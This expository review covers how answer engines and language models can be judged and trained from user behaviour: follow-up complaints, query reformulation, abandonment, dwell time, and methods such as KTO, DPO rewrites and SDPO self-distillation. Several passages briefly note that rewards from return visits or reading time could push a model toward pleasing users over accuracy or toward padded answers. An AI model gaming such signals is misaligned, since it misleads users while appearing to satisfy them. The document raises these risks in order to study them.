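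Requests for more information are the hardest follow-ups to interpret. When a user who has been shown three hotels asks, "How far is each one from the venue?", the answer may have left out the one thing that mattered, or the user may like all three and be choosing between them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had this problem with a conversation in which a user asked a model how it worked, got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The automatic method labeled this a request for clarification. The researchers considered it a new question but admitted that the label was defensible.

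Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, looked for patterns in follow-ups on Cue:, a conversational search engine run by the South Korean company Naver. They sorted the follow-ups by seven motives and eleven actions, some of which, such as asking for the same results in a table, are not complaints. The researchers then had GPT-4 classify 2,061 exchanges from the live service. In tests, it had matched their own labels 73% of the time.

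Users were more likely to restate their request, exclude a condition or replace one with another after an unsatisfactory answer. Someone who writes "leave out the hotels by the airport" is probably less satisfied than someone who asks for more about the second hotel. But outside evaluators, not the users, rated satisfaction. The researchers also dropped exchanges in which the engine had completely failed, so the data exclude the worst answers, where the signal might be clearest.

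Even a clear complaint from a real user may apply only to that user. Someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets a good one, and then says it should be vegan. Under the taxonomy this is an error with a correction, but an engine that learned from it would give vegan recipes to everybody. The example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which used a model to judge whether complaints from real conversations contained something to act on for every future user who asked the same question. The model found that only 47.9% did. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

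The other half may not all be matters of taste, since a complaint could also fail because it gave the engineer nothing to act on. Much of this half could still help an engine adapt to the people who wrote it. This team and Liu and colleagues disagree about how much models in general gain from training on the rest.

### Reformulation, the older version

Search engineers treated reworded queries as a sign of failure long before people could chat with a search engine. They call this rewording query reformulation, and the reformulation rate is the share of searches that users reword.

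In *AGR*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the reformulation rate to measure success on the search engine of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. For seven days they gave the existing retrieval system and a new one 10% of user traffic each. The reformulation rate was 0.69% lower with the new system (95% confidence interval 0.20% to 1.13%), and the researchers concluded that more users were satisfied with their first query.

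A lower rate can also mean that more people gave up. In this test, the share of searches with strongly relevant top results rose by about 0.2% and slightly more people used search at all, so that explanation is less likely. But these users were looking at a list of results, where a bad match is often obvious. A fluent but wrong answer would also lower the rate, because a reader who believes it has no reason to ask again.

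The reformulation rate also means something different when users can ask the system to change what it has made. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) compared two parts of Adobe Express, a design tool, in August 2026. The rate was 33.1% in the template gallery, which works like a search engine, and 44.4% in the chat assistant. Both use the same retrieval system and serve the same population of users. A new query in the gallery meant the templates weren't relevant, while in the chat it mostly meant the user had seen the design and wanted to change it, as in "make it bluer".

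The researchers propose counting search reformulations separately from downstream corrections. A search reformulation is a second attempt to retrieve something for the same unmet need, while a downstream correction changes the output but keeps the retrieved material. For a conference trip, "find hotels nearer the venue" would be a reformulation and "put them in a table" would be a correction. Adobe's logs don't yet record enough to distinguish the two. Even if they did, the retriever could fail without any reformulation, because the language model sometimes compensates for bad documents with its own knowledge.

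On search pages with an AI overview, the old rules predict satisfaction poorly. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected five-point satisfaction ratings for 6,589 queries on a commercial search engine, through a questionnaire placed under the overview. A simple rule that combined clicks and reformulations had a correlation of only about 0.18 with the ratings. The researchers' method, in which a language model interprets each action in light of the query and the overview and then predicts the rating, reached 0.46. Context clearly helps, but a correlation of 0.46 still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

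Microsoft uses reformulation more cautiously. The success metric in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the user reworded the query in a way that suggests struggling, but always together with other behavior, because the researchers consider no single signal sufficient. If an experiment changes the page so much that the metric's other inputs become unreliable, they use reformulation measures or other established measures instead.

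### Whether chat logs stand in for answer engines

Most of the evidence on follow-ups comes from LMSYS and WildChat, neither of which was collected from an answer engine. Many LMSYS users had come to compare models, and Liu and colleagues describe the LMSYS conversations as short, with many odd or ill-defined tasks. More than half of those conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that few people would now choose for finding facts. WildChat is closer to everyday use, but its users were talking to GPT models from 2023.

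Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so users should correct them less often. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found more than twice as much feedback in LMSYS as in the 2019 conversations, and they expect it to keep growing as people demand more of the models and talk to them more naturally. The old logs can't show which effect is stronger today.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released 24,069 conversations with models that search the web, collected between March and May 2025. The prompts involved more fact-finding and help with decisions, and less programming and creative writing, than those on the same platform's general chat service. Simple factual lookups still made up only 19.3%. Only 22.4% of the conversations went beyond one turn, compared with about a third in LMSYS. Some users may have stopped because they had finished comparing answers, since this is an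 evaluation site where they see two anonymous answers side by side and can vote for one.

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) provides a log of 258,935 queries from ordinary use of two Allen Institute for AI research tools between February and August 2025. One tool finds papers, and the other writes a report with citations. People typically made one or two queries per session. The report-writing tool is single-turn, so someone who disliked a report could only submit a new query, as on a search engine. The users are also an unusual group, since they are researchers who had agreed to share their data.

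Kim, Choi and colleagues studied Naver's Cue:, the closest match to a general answer engine, but they sampled only conversations in which the user had sent a second query, so their data can't show how many people stopped after the first. As a rough estimate, if 22.4% of answer-engine conversations continue, as in Search Arena, and 35% of those contain feedback, as in the LMSYS sample, then about 8 conversations in 100 would contain any feedback (0.224 × 0.35 ≈ 0.08), before allowing for feedback the detector misses.

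## Training a model on what users say next

When a user complains, a language model can usually use the complaint to write a better answer. But the improvement ends with the conversation, and the next person who asks the same question gets the original mistake. To make the improvement last, engineers have to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next word is. They therefore need a rule for turning a complaint such as "No, that's last year's venue" into a change in those weights.

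Researchers have tried three ways to train a model on what users say next. They can use the user's reply to label the earlier answer good or bad, have a model rewrite the answer using the user's complaint and train on the rewrite, or compare the probabilities the model gives the words in its answer before and after it sees the complaint.

### Labeling the answer

Reducing a user's follow-up to a label of praise or complaint keeps the least information. An automatic detector assigns the labels, and training makes praised answers more probable and criticized ones less probable. Liu and colleagues tried this with KTO, a training method that accepts single labeled answers, so nobody has to supply a better answer for comparison. The results were inconsistent. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, training on WildChat labels raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model,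 from −19.0 to 11.7. LMSYS labels barely changed its score, and both sets of labels lowered the score of another small model, Vicuna-7B.

Labels can also train a reward model, which predicts how much users would like a response and helps train another model. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one from 186,000 answers in WildChat. They graded the user's reaction to each answer from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and discarded unclear cases. The reward model learns to predict the probabilities that a reaction will be above grade 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus their sum, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

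Such a model can score answers that no user commented on. Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts and trained it to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the answers. Most of the gain depended on generating the answers during training. When the researchers collected them beforehand, the average reached only 58.6.

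Labels based on users' replies can be wrong, because people complain even when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a second model to find and correct 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. When they left these labels uncorrected, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% after correction. An answer engine could have a similar problem whenever it correctly reports that its sources don't contain the answer, since the user may well complain.

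### Rewriting the answer

A model can use the content of a user's complaint to rewrite its answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They searched WildChat for messages in which users tried again with some feedback, which made up 26.5% of all user messages. A model then revised its old answer using the feedback.

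The revision and the original form a pair, and the researchers trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each answer, DPO measures how far training has raised its probability above the level in a frozen copy of the starting model:

gain = log(probability now ÷ probability in the frozen copy)

Training then maximizes log σ(β × (gain of the revision − gain of the original)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β controls how sharply the model separates the two answers. The model's input at this stage excludes the complaint, so the model has to learn to give the better answer the first time. The input includes a summary of the user's tastes, which another model wrote from that person's earlier conversations.

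Most requests have no complaint attached. Jin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of these requests. They gave a reward model the answers and the summary of the user's tastes, and used it to pick the best and worst answers as a pair.

They tested the results on held-out conversations, with OpenAI's o3 judging each new answer against ChatGPT's original. Training on the rewrites raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. Ten human raters, who judged 50 exchanges each, preferred the rewrite-trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

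The control experiment makes the complaints look less important. A model trained on answers written from scratch, without the complaint or the old answer, reached 46.3%. So about 14 of the 19.5 points came from training on new answers of any kind, and fewer than 6 from what users had said. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test in which a language model judges answers to general requests, the scores were almost the same with the complaints (35.2%) as without them (34.7%), up from 20.9% at the start.

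Filtering mattered more. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without these filters, the gain in the user-based test shrank from more than 22 points to 2.5. Some complaints in the data may also not fit the answers they follow, because users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers replaced with answers Llama reconstructed from the surrounding conversation.

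### Scoring each word in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that a model often does better once it has seen the user's complaint. They train it to respond that way before the user complains, using neither labels nor rewrites.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every possible token a probability, based on the conversation and the answer so far. The researchers compute these probabilities a second time with the user's follow-up added to the prompt, under a note that it is a future message the model should use to guide its answer. They call the second set the hindsight distribution. Each token in the original answer then gets a score, which they call its advantage:

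advantage = log [ p(token given history and follow-up) ÷ p(token given history) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer that comes before the token. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

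| Token in the answer | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | log(1.1) ≈ +0.1 |
| the comma | 0.40 | 0.02 | log(0.05) ≈ −3.0 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.30 | log(0.5) ≈ −0.7 |

The comma receives most of the penalty because the answer should have stopped there, even though the user never mentioned it. A single good-or-bad label for the whole answer would have penalized the correct "YES" too.

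The full algorithm, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), repeats five steps:

1. The model reads the conversation and writes an answer, and the system stores the probability of each token.
2. The user replies.
3. The same model scores the same answer again, this time with the reply in its prompt.
4. The system subtracts the old log-probabilities from the new ones to get the advantages.
5. An update to the weights makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable.

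Distillation normally means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Here the teacher is the same model with more information, and the researchers hold it fixed during each update. The loss is the sum, over all positions in the answer, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the model's ordinary distribution and its hindsight distribution. If the model draws a token from its ordinary distribution, the expected advantage equals minus the divergence. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the update in step 5 is, on average, the same as the one that reduces the loss.

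They also argue that the method trains the model toward what the user wants. If users choose their next message with probability proportional to the exponential of some hidden reward, and the model updates on that message as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would, then the expected advantage of a whole answer equals the user's reward minus a normalizing term. The researchers call these assumptions idealized. Even if they hold, the normalizing term varies from answer to answer, so the answer with the highest advantage may not have the highest reward. The reward also reflects whatever the person typing wants, and the researchers warn that the method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to talk the model into something unsafe.

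Irrelevant messages do little harm. When a user asked for a draft email and then typed a multiplication problem, the advantages were close to zero throughout the draft. When the user instead asked for a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. A change of topic occasionally produced slightly positive advantages, so the method may slightly reward a wrong answer when the user moves on without correcting it.

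In an answer engine, this method can trace an error to particular words in the answer, but not to the documents behind it. If the engine took last year's venue from an outdated page, the update makes the venue's name less probable but doesn't change the retriever. The same calculation could in principle score the search queries, since a language model writes those too, but Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test it on search.

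### Gains on four models, and one regression

The training data came from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat filtered for signs of feedback. About 6,000 of its 20,000 conversations had no follow-up from the user. The remaining 14,000 gave around 50,000 interactions, each containing the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message.

Ideally, a model learns from answers it has just written, but the researchers were training Qwen and Olmo models on logged answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Learning from another system's choices is called off-policy learning. The standard correction resembles inverse propensity weighting because it divides by the probability that the original system would write each token. The logs don't contain those probabilities, so the researchers used the logged answers without the correction, which they acknowledge gives a biased approximation. Estimating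 the missing probabilities made no meaningful difference in early experiments.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard (math and coding) | ArenaHard (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
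| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained the most on general requests but had the one clear regression, dropping from 9.0 to 7.8 in math and coding. The researchers suspect that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. Several of the Olmo changes are a few tenths of a point and could be noise.

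The gains didn't come from copying the logged answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers directly, its AlpacaEval score fell by half, to 18.9. They also repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B with 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The AlpacaEval gain shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the math and coding score fell slightly below its starting point.

An outside test of SDPO was less favorable. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, ran it with simulated users as a baseline for their own method. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.17 to 49.56, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.81 to 48.69. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, which may partly explain the weak results, but the off-policy approximation is a poor explanation because each model was trained on its own answers.

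### The form of the feedback

Li and colleagues think the problem is that SDPO learns from the user's entire message. A user may correct a fact, ask for an analogy and request a poem in one reply. The researchers sort the parts of each reply into three groups: fixes that every valid answer to the original question must satisfy, optional preferences, and parts with nothing to learn from. In the real conversations they used, about 19% of the parts were fixes and 43% were preferences.

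Their system uses self-distillation to train the fixes into the model's default behavior. The preferences train a separate module that decides whether to suggest a change to each finished answer. This approach raised the averages to 55.85 for Qwen and 53.22 for Ministral. When the researchers sent fixes and preferences through the same path, Ministral's average dropped to 51.05, presumably because individual users' preferences changed the default behavior for everyone.

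They also measured how often the first feedback on a task was relevant, diagnostic, specific and possible to act on. Simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real feedback. That casts doubt on every result from simulated users, including those on personalization. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a model play a user who liked short, casual answers, and after only 50 interactions the trained model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time, but real users are unlikely to be as consistent as the simulated one.

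Even accurate feedback can lead training to penalize the wrong words. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on math problems, using as feedback either a complete reference solution or a critique that repeated the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote the faulty ones. Training with the critique produced 35.8% correct answers, compared with 30.6% for the reference solution.

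The reference solution did worse because it used different wording and a different approach, which lowered the probability of nearly every token in the model's attempt, including the correct ones. Feedback that noted a step was correct without repeating it had a similar effect. The test had only 30 problems, and the critic was another model, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. If the pattern holds for users, a correction like "the venue is wrong, it's the congress center" should give a cleaner training signal than a replacement itinerary pasted into the chat.

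*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with hindsight. A judge model votes on whether the user's reply suggests the previous answer was good, bad or neither. If the reply contains a real correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint, which replaces the raw message in the hindsight prompt. Labels are available after almost every turn, while hints are rarer but carry more detail. With simulated users, the model needed an average of 14.1 sessions to learn their preferences from labels alone, 29.7 from hints alone and 10.3 from both. The preferences were easy to check, such as no bold text or at least 100 tokens of grading comments.

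Wang and colleagues also found that some log-probability differences were extreme enough to destabilize training, so they capped them. They used a cap of 1 in this experiment, so the comma's −3.0 would count as −1.0.

### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions whose original answers had drawn complaints. They gave it the question and the complaint in one version, and only the question in the other. They then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 20,000 conversations of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results on WildBench and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 shorter questions written by researchers.

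| Source of conversations | Model | MT-Bench, without → with the complaint | WildBench, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but lowered them in all four WildBench comparisons. Vicuna's WildBench score ended up below the 26.0 it scored before this training.

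One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at wishes users haven't expressed. This would be the same problem as in the vegan pasta example, where the model applies one user's later wish to everyone's answer.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Jin and colleagues' gains, because Liu and colleagues trained by imitation on unfiltered rewrites. Jin and colleagues also found that imitation worked less well than learning from pairs, and that unfiltered complaints added little.

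Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in their 2026 paper that the complaints are useful and the evaluations are at fault. They took 1,000 real complaints that a model had judged relevant to every user and had two models revise the criticized answers, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, checked whether each revision resolved the complaint. Including the complaint raised the resolution rate from 70% to 89% for the large model, Gemini-3-Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the small one, Qwen3-8B.

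Yet when Gemini-3.1-Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it more often chose the one written without the complaint. In cases where only the revision written with the complaint resolved the issue, Gemini preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model (215 cases) and 54% for the small one (274 cases).

They ran a cleaner version of the experiment by planting errors in 2,000 answers to hard questions. They swapped cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, replaced a name or reversed a logical condition. Feedback that explained the fix raised the large model's resolution rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small one's from 49.2% to 80.8%. A bare "Nope" also helped a little. In the decisive cases, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for the large model and about 81% for the small one.

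The judge chose an original answer over a copy with planted errors at least 96% of the time. It failed more often when a model had rewritten both answers, so that they also differed in many other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained relatively more changes to style, which seem to have influenced its choices.

### How well the reply holds up

The planted errors are good evidence that AI judges can miss real corrections, at least in math and coding, but the evidence from real conversations is weaker. Human annotators checked the "resolved" labels, and agreement was high on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but low on 63 usable natural examples (kappa 0.24). Kappa can be low despite decent raw agreement when nearly all the labels are the same, so 0.24 doesn't prove that most of them are wrong. But each decisive case needs two correct labels, one for each revision. If each label independently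 had an 80% chance of being right, both would be right in only 64% of cases. The 34% and 54% figures could therefore include many cases where the judge had no clearly corrected answer to choose.

The resolution test also favors revisions written with the complaint, since it measures whether the answer did what the user then requested, even if the user was mistaken. The direct comparison is biased against these revisions because the judge sees only the original conversation, not the user's later objection. Liu and colleagues had partly addressed this by showing the complaint to a reward model, but it still chose the complaint-based rewrite over the one from scratch only 48% of the time, up from 19% without the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted people to make the comparison, but their annotators found the answers too long and specialized to judge reliably.

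The reply also involved no training. A model can use a complaint to improve its current answer, yet learn a bad habit when trained on that complaint, as Liu and colleagues suspected had happened on WildBench. Some of Mistral's 20-point loss there might also be due to a judge that favors polished answers, if the complaint-based answers were plainer, but neither experiment can separate the two effects.

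If the reply is right, it also creates a problem for Jin and colleagues, who used a reward model to filter out bad rewrites. A reward model with the same weakness as the judge would also discard some real corrections, especially those the model couldn't have produced on its own.

Human raters could settle much of this by comparing a model trained with the complaints to one trained on the same questions without them, but none of these studies did so. Jin and colleagues came closest, but their raters compared the trained models only with the untrained one. An answer engine can look up whether the conference really has moved to the congress center before it trains on the user's correction, a check these chat experiments lacked. That would work for disputed facts, but not for requests for a shorter answer.

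## Leaving, reading time and pointer movement

Training on follow-ups only works if users write them, and about 92% of conversations contain no comment on the answer. The engine can still record when the user left, how long the answer was on their screen, how far they scrolled and, on a computer, where they moved the pointer. This data is plentiful and takes no extra effort from the user, but it is harder to interpret than a complaint because the same behavior can follow a good or bad answer.

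### Good abandonment

Abandonment means ending a search or conversation with no further recorded action. Search engineers generally treated it as failure, since someone who neither clicked a result nor tried another query had apparently found nothing. But by 2009, results pages also displayed weather reports, stock prices and phone numbers, so some people left because the page had already given them what they wanted. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*.

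The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from a week of the company's logs in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned if the user clicked nothing and searched for nothing else in the next 24 hours. For each query, they judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. Such a page could help someone converting dollars to pounds, but someone looking for free ringtones would still need the download itself.

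| Country | Phone queries a results page could have answered | PC queries a results page could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These shares of abandoned queries are upper bounds and include queries that the researchers marked "maybe". The researchers found that the results page Google actually returned clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable PC queries. They suggested that the rate was higher on phones because web pages were slow and awkward to open there, so people asked for things they could read on the results page.

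The researchers had only the queries, so they didn't know what any user wanted or thought, and this could mislead them. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui" on his phone to find out which university was playing. The results page gave him the name, but the researchers would have ruled out good abandonment because the query looks like an attempt to reach the university's website.

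In 2009, few results pages answered the question themselves. An answer engine is supposed to do so every time, so successful sessions normally end in good abandonment. The 24-hour rule also stops working, because someone who uses the engine several times a day will almost always ask something else within 24 hours. Engineers have to work out whether the next question is about the same need.

### How much leaving changes the odds

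Suppose 70% of an engine's answers satisfy the user. After a satisfying answer, 80% of users leave at once, and after an unsatisfying one, 50% do. Then:

satisfied and left: 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56

dissatisfied and left: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

probability that a user who left was satisfied: 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.15) ≈ 0.79

The engineer would have put the chance that the user was satisfied at 70% before the user left and 79% afterward. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two leaving rates, which is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 here. If satisfied and dissatisfied users left equally often, leaving would provide no evidence of satisfaction. Staying changes the estimate more in this example, lowering it from 70% to 48% (0.14 ÷ 0.29).

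The ambiguity also affects comparisons between two versions of an engine. If a new version satisfied 80% of users instead of 70%, the share who left at once would rise from 71% to 74%. The share would rise by the same amount if the new version satisfied no more people but discouraged the others, so that 60% of them gave up at once instead of 50% (0.56 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.74). More traffic would make the estimate of 74% more precise but wouldn't show which had happened.

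Real data can be even less informative. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to judge queries from the logs of a mobile digital assistant. The workers thought the user was satisfied in 45% of 3,489 abandoned queries, and in 49% of those that the user didn't go on to reword. The increase is so small because about 75% of dissatisfied users didn't reword either, compared with 88% of satisfied ones. The workers were guessing from the query, a screenshot and the neighboring queries, and two workers agreed only 73% of the time, so some of the labels are wrong.

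People also leave for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they had abandoned a search, at the moment they left and in a later survey, and found that one in five abandoned searches had nothing to do with satisfaction. A phone call, for instance, can interrupt both satisfied and dissatisfied users, which brings the rates at which the two groups leave closer together. For these reasons, the higher rate of ended sessions that Pew Research Center found after AI summaries can't show whether the summaries were good.

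### What users do after leaving

An engineer can learn more by waiting to see what the user does next. Asking the same question again soon afterward is a fairly clear sign that the first answer failed. In the same example, suppose that 20% of the dissatisfied users who left and 2% of the satisfied ones return within an hour with the same question. Out of 100 answers, 71 users leave and about 4 of them return. Only 27% of those who return were satisfied with the first answer. Of the 67 or so who don't return, 82% were satisfied, compared with 79% of all the users who left.

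An engine can therefore use repeated questions to identify a few bad answers with some confidence, but the absence of a repeat adds little evidence that an answer was good. The engine also has to recognize that "SIGIR hotels" and "where should I stay for the conference" are the same request. Even an exact repeat may come from someone who liked the answer but closed the tab too soon.

Williams and colleagues also ran a study in which 60 people looked up quick facts on a phone and rated their own satisfaction. Of all the signals they measured, whether the user reworded a query correlated most strongly with satisfaction, at −0.35. However, their labeling rule partly caused this correlation. The participants rated whole tasks, so when a task ended well, the researchers labeled its last query satisfying and all the earlier ones dissatisfying, which meant that a query someone reworded automatically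 counted as dissatisfying. In the crowd workers' judgments, which didn't use that rule, the correlation was only −0.15.

Switching to another engine may be stronger evidence, because the user has decided that asking the same engine again isn't worth the trouble. But the engine they leave usually can't observe the switch. The browser's maker might, and researchers can if volunteers install tracking software, as in the August 2026 experiment on Google's AI Mode, which detected moves to rival search engines. A switch can also follow a good answer, if the user wants to check it elsewhere or has learned the name of a hotel and now wants to book a room.

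Returning the next day is a different kind of evidence because it reflects the user's opinion of the whole service. Operators care about it for commercial reasons, and it seems hard for an engine to keep people coming back with answers they consider useless. But it is a slow way to judge answers, because the engineer has to wait at least a day for each observation and gets only one per user per day, however many questions the user asks.

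It also takes a lot of users to detect a small improvement. A standard rule of thumb gives the number needed in each half of an experiment:

users per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the current return rate and d is the change the engineer wants to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. If 40% of users return the next day and a better model would raise that to 40.5%, each group needs about 16 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 0.005² = 153,600 users. A large company can recruit that many in an afternoon, but a small one may not have enough users.

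Many things besides quality affect whether someone returns. People who use an engine for work may not use it on weekends. Others return because it is the default on their phone. A person planning a trip may need it for only two weeks. Random assignment balances these differences between the groups in an experiment, but it can't show why a new version changed the return rate. For example, a complete answer to a tax question may remove the need for a second visit, while a partial one may bring the user back the next morning.

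Return visits are harder to attribute to a particular answer than clicks on a dislike button, which apply to one answer. If someone asks eight questions on Monday and returns on Tuesday, the engine has one observation for eight answers. Return visits are therefore better for comparing versions of an engine than for labeling answers for training. A model trained to bring people back may also learn to please them at the expense of accuracy.

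### Time on the answer

Dwell time on a web page gave search engineers some idea of whether a click had satisfied the user. The nearest equivalent on an answer engine is how long people spend on the answer. On a phone, the engine can estimate this from the viewport (the visible part of the page), because only a few results fit on the screen at once.

*Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search* (Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014) compared viewport records with eye-tracking data. The researchers gave participants short tasks on a Nexus 4 phone and got usable recordings from 24 people. Each task came with a fixed query, and the researchers varied whether the box at the top of the results answered the question. For the query "golden gate bridge", a task might ask for the bridge's length, which was in the information panel, or its tolls, which weren't. In a second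 round, they replaced the panel with an instant answer, such as a stock price.

| Type of box | Seconds on screen, relevant → irrelevant | Scrolls down, relevant → irrelevant | Satisfaction out of 7, relevant → irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information panel | 3.96 → 5.38 | 1.77 → 3.32 | 6.03 → 5.39 |
| Instant answer | 1.96 → 3.64 | 1.33 → 2.96 | 6.25 → 5.08 |

Irrelevant boxes stayed on screen longer, although the researchers had expected people to reject them sooner. Their explanation is that the boxes were about the right subject, so people had to read all of the text to find out it lacked what they needed. However, the eye tracker found no clear difference in how long people looked at the boxes, so some of the extra seconds may have passed while a box was visible but the person was reading something else.

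Lagun and colleagues describe an earlier desktop experiment that found the opposite, with relevant panels drawing more attention and longer hovers than irrelevant ones. The layout may explain the difference. On a desktop the panel was to the right of the results, where people could ignore it if it looked unhelpful, while on a phone it was among the results and they had to get past it. The same amount of time spent on a panel can therefore reflect interest in one layout and difficulty in another.

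Scrolling past an instant answer was a better sign that it had failed. When the answer was irrelevant, people spent 56% of their viewing time on the results below it, compared with 32% when it was relevant. This signal could still work for an AI Overview, which has ordinary results underneath. A chat window has no results below the answer, and people have to scroll just to read a long one.

The viewport was a reasonable but imperfect guide to where people looked. A result's share of viewport time correlated with its share of gaze time at 0.69, which accounts for about half the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Almost 70% of people's attention was on the top half of the screen, so an engineer could improve the estimate by giving more weight to results shown there.

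Williams and colleagues also measured viewing time, dividing each moment among the items on the screen according to their size:

reading time for an answer = sum of (seconds in each view × share of the screen the answer filled)

An answer that filled half the screen for six seconds and a quarter of it for four seconds would get 3 + 1 = 4 seconds. Total time on the results page did not correlate significantly with satisfaction in either of their datasets. Time on the answers correlated positively with satisfaction, but even after the researchers adjusted for the answers' size, the correlation never exceeded about 0.11, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. People who swiped more were slightly less satisfied.

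These weak signals were more useful together. A classifier that combined viewing behavior with information about the session, such as query length and rewording, correctly labeled 75% of the abandoned queries in the 60-person study and 68% of those that the crowd workers had judged. Labeling every abandoned query as dissatisfied would have scored 68% and 55%, and assuming that everyone who left without rewording was satisfied would have scored 61% and 53%. The participants in the 60-person study were mostly young people with a computer science background looking up facts such as a sports score, so the 75% may not apply to longer answers or other users.

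### How length distorts reading time

Williams and colleagues left out most features that the search engine controls, such as whether the page contained a weather answer. These features helped predict satisfaction, but a system trained to increase predicted satisfaction could do so by displaying weather answers whether or not anyone wanted them. Answer length creates a similar problem for an answer engine, because the engine chooses how much to write and longer answers take longer to read.

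Suppose two answers give the address of a conference venue in their opening lines, but one is 80 words long and the other 400. Someone who reads four words a second and finishes both will spend 20 seconds on the short answer and 100 on the long one. If reading time is used as a reward, training will favor the long answer, even though the reader didn't need the extra 320 words.

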